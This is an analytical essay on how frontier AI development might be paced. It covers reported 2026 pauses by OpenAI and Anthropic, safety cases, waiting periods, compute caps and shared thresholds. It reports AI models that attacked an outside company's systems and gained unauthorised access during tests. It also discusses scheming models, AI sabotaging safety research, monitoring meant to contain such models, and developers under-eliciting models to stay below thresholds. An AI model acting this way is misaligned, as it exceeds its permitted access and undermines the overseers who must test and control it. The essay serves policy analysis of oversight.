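A British offshore operator can't start production until HSE accepts its safety case. If HSE finds a gap, the operator loses money from the delay, but HSE doesn't. An AI company that judges its own model loses money itself if it delays, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a bad release.

A simple calculation shows how this can change the decision. Let *q* be the probability that the safety case hides a serious flaw, *f* the chance that more testing would find it, *L* the total loss if nobody does, and *C* the cost of the delay. Ignoring the cost of delay to customers, waiting is worthwhile for society when:

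*q* × *f* × *L* > *C*

If the company would bear only a share *s* of the loss, waiting is worthwhile for the company when:

*s* × *q* × *f* × *L* > *C*

If *q* is 1 per cent, *f* is 50 per cent and *L* is $100 billion, testing prevents an expected loss of $500 million, which justifies a delay costing $200 million. A company that would bear a tenth of the loss saves only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to go ahead. Waiting is even less attractive if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, because the delay may then prevent very little harm and the company also loses customers.

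Regulators have the opposite bias, towards caution, because people blame them more for accidents than for delays to useful products. Fingleton's taskforce complained of this kind of caution in nuclear power. It can make a regulator too slow, but the regulator's income doesn't depend on what it decides.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*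 (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider slowdown. The company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test the safeguards. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

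Altman said that no single event had led to the pause, and that unreleased models were showing "various degrees" of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. 杨 also reports, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. Its staff had underestimated the model and had not applied the tools to the test that went wrong. A safety case for that test could have included an excellent argument about monitoring and still been worthless, because the tools were not in use.

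OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of that cost was monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing a task needs. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about five-sixths of capacity (1/1.2) for the work being monitored. The company also moved many researchers to alignment and monitoring. Its executives did not estimate the total delay, though Altman expected the slowdown to affect later releases more than the next one.

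The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI's business. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that its quarterly revenue had grown 18 per cent to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons not to stop, which makes the pause more credible as a safety measure. Some users still suspected that it was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't rule that out, because OpenAI did not say what evidence would be enough to restart the largest run.

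### Anthropic's decision in the same month

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, between OpenAI's two announcements. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, even though it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased "Model 2" than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The company had no plans to release the model. It was therefore limiting the model's use on incomplete evidence, but the limit did not apply to its employees, who were using the model heavily for coding and for generating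 data.

The contrast with OpenAI was smaller than it first appeared. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, where models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some of the riskier environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

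### Why the conclusions differed

Part of the difference comes from the rules each company had set itself. OpenAI's framework required protections during development once a model might be at the Critical level, so an inconclusive test result was enough to slow the work. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy had a comparable rule, which committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company dropped this language in February 2026 because of competition. By August, Anthropic could choose to slow down, but reaching a threshold no longer automatically required it to.

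The companies were also answering different questions. OpenAI was deciding whether particular training runs could go ahead in computing clusters it had just found to be insecure. Anthropic was assessing its overall risk from models up to mid-July. A company can believe, without contradiction, that its overall risk is low and that a few training environments are temporarily too dangerous to run.

Anthropic had arguably taken some of its delay earlier. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and let each team return only after meeting set criteria. In early August, OpenAI still had much of this kind of work to do.

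But Anthropic's conclusion that no pause was necessary depended on the safeguards being followed, and they were not followed everywhere. Its spring security work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, and that is where its models got onto the internet. There was also the eleven-month gap in its biological filters, which the company disclosed in the risk report itself. Anyone who reads such a conclusion should ask for evidence that staff are following the safeguards now, everywhere the model runs.

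These explanations are partly guesswork, since neither company published its internal discussions. Incidents seem to have prompted both pauses more than any safety document did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but called them "ad hoc decisions". Adler wanted all the leading companies to slow down in a way that outsiders could predict and verify.

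### A six-week delay without an incident

Weeks later, in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer.

In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's parameters. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work that advances capabilities, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

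Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks. Investors didn't seem to mind the pause, and Anthropic's shares jumped, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay need not be a commercial disaster.

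Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That leaves the company to decide how much progress is enough. If Anthropic published its criteria before January, outsiders could judge whether it had met them when it ended the delay.

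### Greenblatt's doubts about high-assurance cases

These delays lasted weeks, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in January 2025 that a high-assurance safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work would take years. He also argued that companies would not wait for it. By a high-assurance case he meant a thorough argument that a company's AI has less than a 0.25 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's whole lifetime. He put a company's chance of producing such a case below 20 per cent if it built this AI within four years.

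Security is the first obstacle. The company would have to protect the model's parameters from the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity.

The second is scheming. He considers it reasonably likely in such a powerful model, and doubts that tests could rule it out. If all the evidence were favourable, which he thinks is perhaps 15 per cent likely, he might lower his estimate of scheming to about 3 per cent. The company would still have to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent.

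The company could try to argue that its monitoring and restrictions would contain a scheming model. Greenblatt gave a 40 per cent chance that reducing the risk tenfold in this way would be infeasible at a cost the company could bear. If that is independent of the 15 per cent chance of favourable evidence, the chance of getting both the evidence and the reduction is about 9 per cent (0.15 × 0.6). Even then, the remaining risk from scheming would be 0.3 per cent, slightly over the limit.

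Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety research. Greenblatt calculated that, on optimistic assumptions, they could add the equivalent of about six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times as fast, and the company would first need good reason to believe those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop just because it had no safety case. The pause would probably last many years, and a company that paused alone would no longer be competitive. He didn't think a relatively responsible company should pause alone, because it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. He expected companies to continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year. He thought at least some would pause if they believed that risk was above 50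 per cent.

His probabilities are personal judgements, and someone who already thinks scheming is unlikely would need much less evidence to rule it out. The events of 2026 have so far fitted his forecast fairly well. Companies proved more willing to announce pauses than they had seemed in early 2025, but he had predicted that they would spend little time on safety delays, and two to six weeks is a short time. His argument also concerns a very strict standard for very powerful AI, so it doesn't rule out a useful safety case for a weaker model or a less ambitious claim.

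### Westover's case against pacing by safety case

Greenblatt expected companies to proceed without an adequate safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, worries that they will proceed with a bad one that somebody has approved. Westover argues against a policy that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development until it has dealt with their objections. The post was written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

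One objection is that such a policy stops the work too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. If recognising the danger and halting the work takes two months, and the model's skill doubles every 3.6 months, the company has to begin when its model has only about two-thirds of the dangerous level of skill. Stopping late also leaves little time to reach an international agreement. A company that accepts some loss by slowing down now gives others a better reason to trust it than one that promises to stop later.

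Even if a company decides not to deploy a dangerous model, a hostile state may still steal the method for building it. And if a test result can block deployment, the company has a reason not to run the test. Skipping it would leave the public less aware of what the models can do.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies and investors pressed them to approve models, so dangerous development would continue "with a stamp of approval". The Nimrod's safety case provided false approval of this kind, even though engineers understood aircraft far better than anyone understands a frontier model. Loose standards would also let auditors favour one company over another. Or auditors might be too cautious and delay safe models so long that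 a hostile country got ahead.

The first objection is partly about scope. A regulator could require the case before training instead of before deployment, as OpenAI's September guidelines do for its RL documentation, and could require it to cover the theft of parameters and research secrets. It could also set the limit low enough to allow for delays in stopping. The second objection is much harder to answer. A reviewer can reject a case because a premise is false. But where there is no established method for showing that a model is safe, two competent reviewers may disagree about whether to accept the same argument, and the company will prefer the reviewer who accepts it.

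### What defenders of safety cases reply

Defenders think a required safety case can be useful even if it falls far short of proof. A company that must explain why its monitoring is good enough has a reason to improve the monitoring first. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 framework, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Working on safety cases led him to consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but would still occur among millions of users.

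Writing the argument down also lets other people find its gaps. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but the August report changed his mind because it contained a lot of new, sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. A risk report isn't quite a safety case, but publishing it gave critics something specific to criticise. Clymer himself thinks companies should for now concentrate on reporting the risks they see.

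The benefit of a test depends on what the company does if the result is bad. Greenblatt worries that people are building tests for safety cases even though nobody would act differently if the tests revealed danger. A company could guard against this by writing down its response to a bad result before running the test. If its managers can't agree on any result that would delay the model, the test may still teach researchers something, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard.

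Westover wants governments to consider risk assessments when they set the pace of AI development. The dispute is mainly over whether a favourable assessment should be enough for a company to proceed. If auditors can be wrong or under pressure, there is a good argument for adding a way to slow or stop development that doesn't depend on their verdict.

### Fixed waits before internal use

The simplest way to delay use of a model is to set a waiting period, such as the 10 to 90 days of safety testing that annawang proposes before internal use. This period might have to get longer because problems involving groups of agents, memory or very long tasks are hard to find in a short test. A company that wrongly claimed its model was too weak for the rule to apply would face a penalty.

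Ten days would be short by existing standards. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of those weeks actively evaluating it.

A fixed wait is easy to check because the company files a fingerprint of the checkpoint with the auditor, who then only has to count the days. But the fingerprint identifies only the model's parameters, so a company could give an older, already cleared model better tools, or run many more copies of it, without starting a new wait. Developers might also argue about what counts as safety testing, since asking a model to improve the company's software can be both a test and useful work. The wait also ends on schedule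 whether or not anyone has tested the model well, and if tests reveal a serious problem late in the wait, someone still has to decide what to do when it ends.

Amodei's proposed legislation would require a longer wait and do more to address the quality of the testing. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his other measures, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, half the minimum in the EU's code.

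Amodei describes the wait as a control rod, the part of a reactor that slows the chain reaction. Here, the chain reaction is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already cleared for use, which would be only slightly weaker. At METR's latest rate, time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days.

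Amodei hoped in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", but on this estimate his wait would provide far less. The estimate depends on a forecast about systems nobody has built. Even if the total delay were short, the wait could be worthwhile because outside evaluators would have two or three months with each new model before it started to influence the next one. But a company that adopted the long version alone could lose much of its lead, so the proposal probably needs a law, and a national law would not bind foreign competitors.

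Both proposals deliberately restrict internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying only the public release, because the company can continue to develop the model and use it privately. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton suggests a rule with no fixed period, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This would keep the public informed and protect the companies' revenue, but it would also give companies a reason to release models they ought to withhold. Under the rule, for instance, Anthropic could have kept using the unfiltered Mythos 5 for internal research only by releasing it to everyone, unless the law counted the filtered public version as the same model.

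### Limits on computing power

Westover prefers a temporary limit on AI research itself. One version would ban companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another would cap the computing power they use for such research, either at zero or at 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026. These limits are much stricter than Amodei's, and Westover sees them as a stopgap while governments seek an international agreement and researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

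An advantage of capping computing power is that chips and electricity are physical and hard to hide on a large scale. An inspector can see that a data centre is busy without understanding the models it runs, but it is harder to tell what the chips are being used for. The same cluster can serve customers in the morning and train an experimental model at night, and a company could relabel research as product development or safety work.

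The cap would also weaken as methods improved. If researchers learned to get three times as much from each chip every year, then after about two years 10 per cent of today's computing power would achieve as much as all of it does now. The cap would restrict useful research as well, including work on alignment, unless the rules exempted it. An exemption would again raise the question of who decides which research qualifies.

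| Rule | What someone still has to judge | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang's wait of 10 to 90 days | Whether the model is substantially more capable than the last one cleared | Staff work with a slightly older model | The company upgrades the tools of an older model, or tests badly |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, with outside testing | The same, and whether the testing is adequate | A larger loss of research speed, especially if rivals don't wait | Research continues almost as fast with the previous model |
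| Westover's limits on computing power | What counts as AI research | Slower progress of all kinds, including some safety work | Companies relabel the work, move it abroad or use chips more efficiently |
| Thresholds shared between companies | Whether a model has reached the threshold | Long negotiations, and delays for whoever gets there first | Companies set the level too high, test weakly or don't join |

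### Shared thresholds

After OpenAI's pause, Altman said that the industry would eventually have to coordinate around common safety standards, and that OpenAI would act on its own until then, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). Under such standards, companies would agree in advance to hold any model that reaches a certain level of capability until its developer has put particular safeguards in place. The first company to reach that level would know that its rivals faced the same rule, so waiting would put it at less of a disadvantage.

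OpenAI has not yet said what the thresholds should be. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by companies and for government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. It also promised concrete proposals on pacing soon. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the same purpose. Lawfulness matters because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could break competition law, so governments would probably have to take part or give permission.

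Of the four alternatives, shared thresholds would depend most on judgement. Companies would have to agree on the tests, and each would want a threshold that its own next model could stay below. A developer could make little effort to bring out its model's best performance and so stay below the threshold without misreporting any scores. Outside testers could repeat the measurements only if they had access to the model and the best available tools.

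Companies would also have to agree what to do when tests are inconclusive. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It never showed that the model had, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. If an agreement took effect only when a company had proved its own model dangerous, the company could avoid the delay by testing the model less thoroughly.
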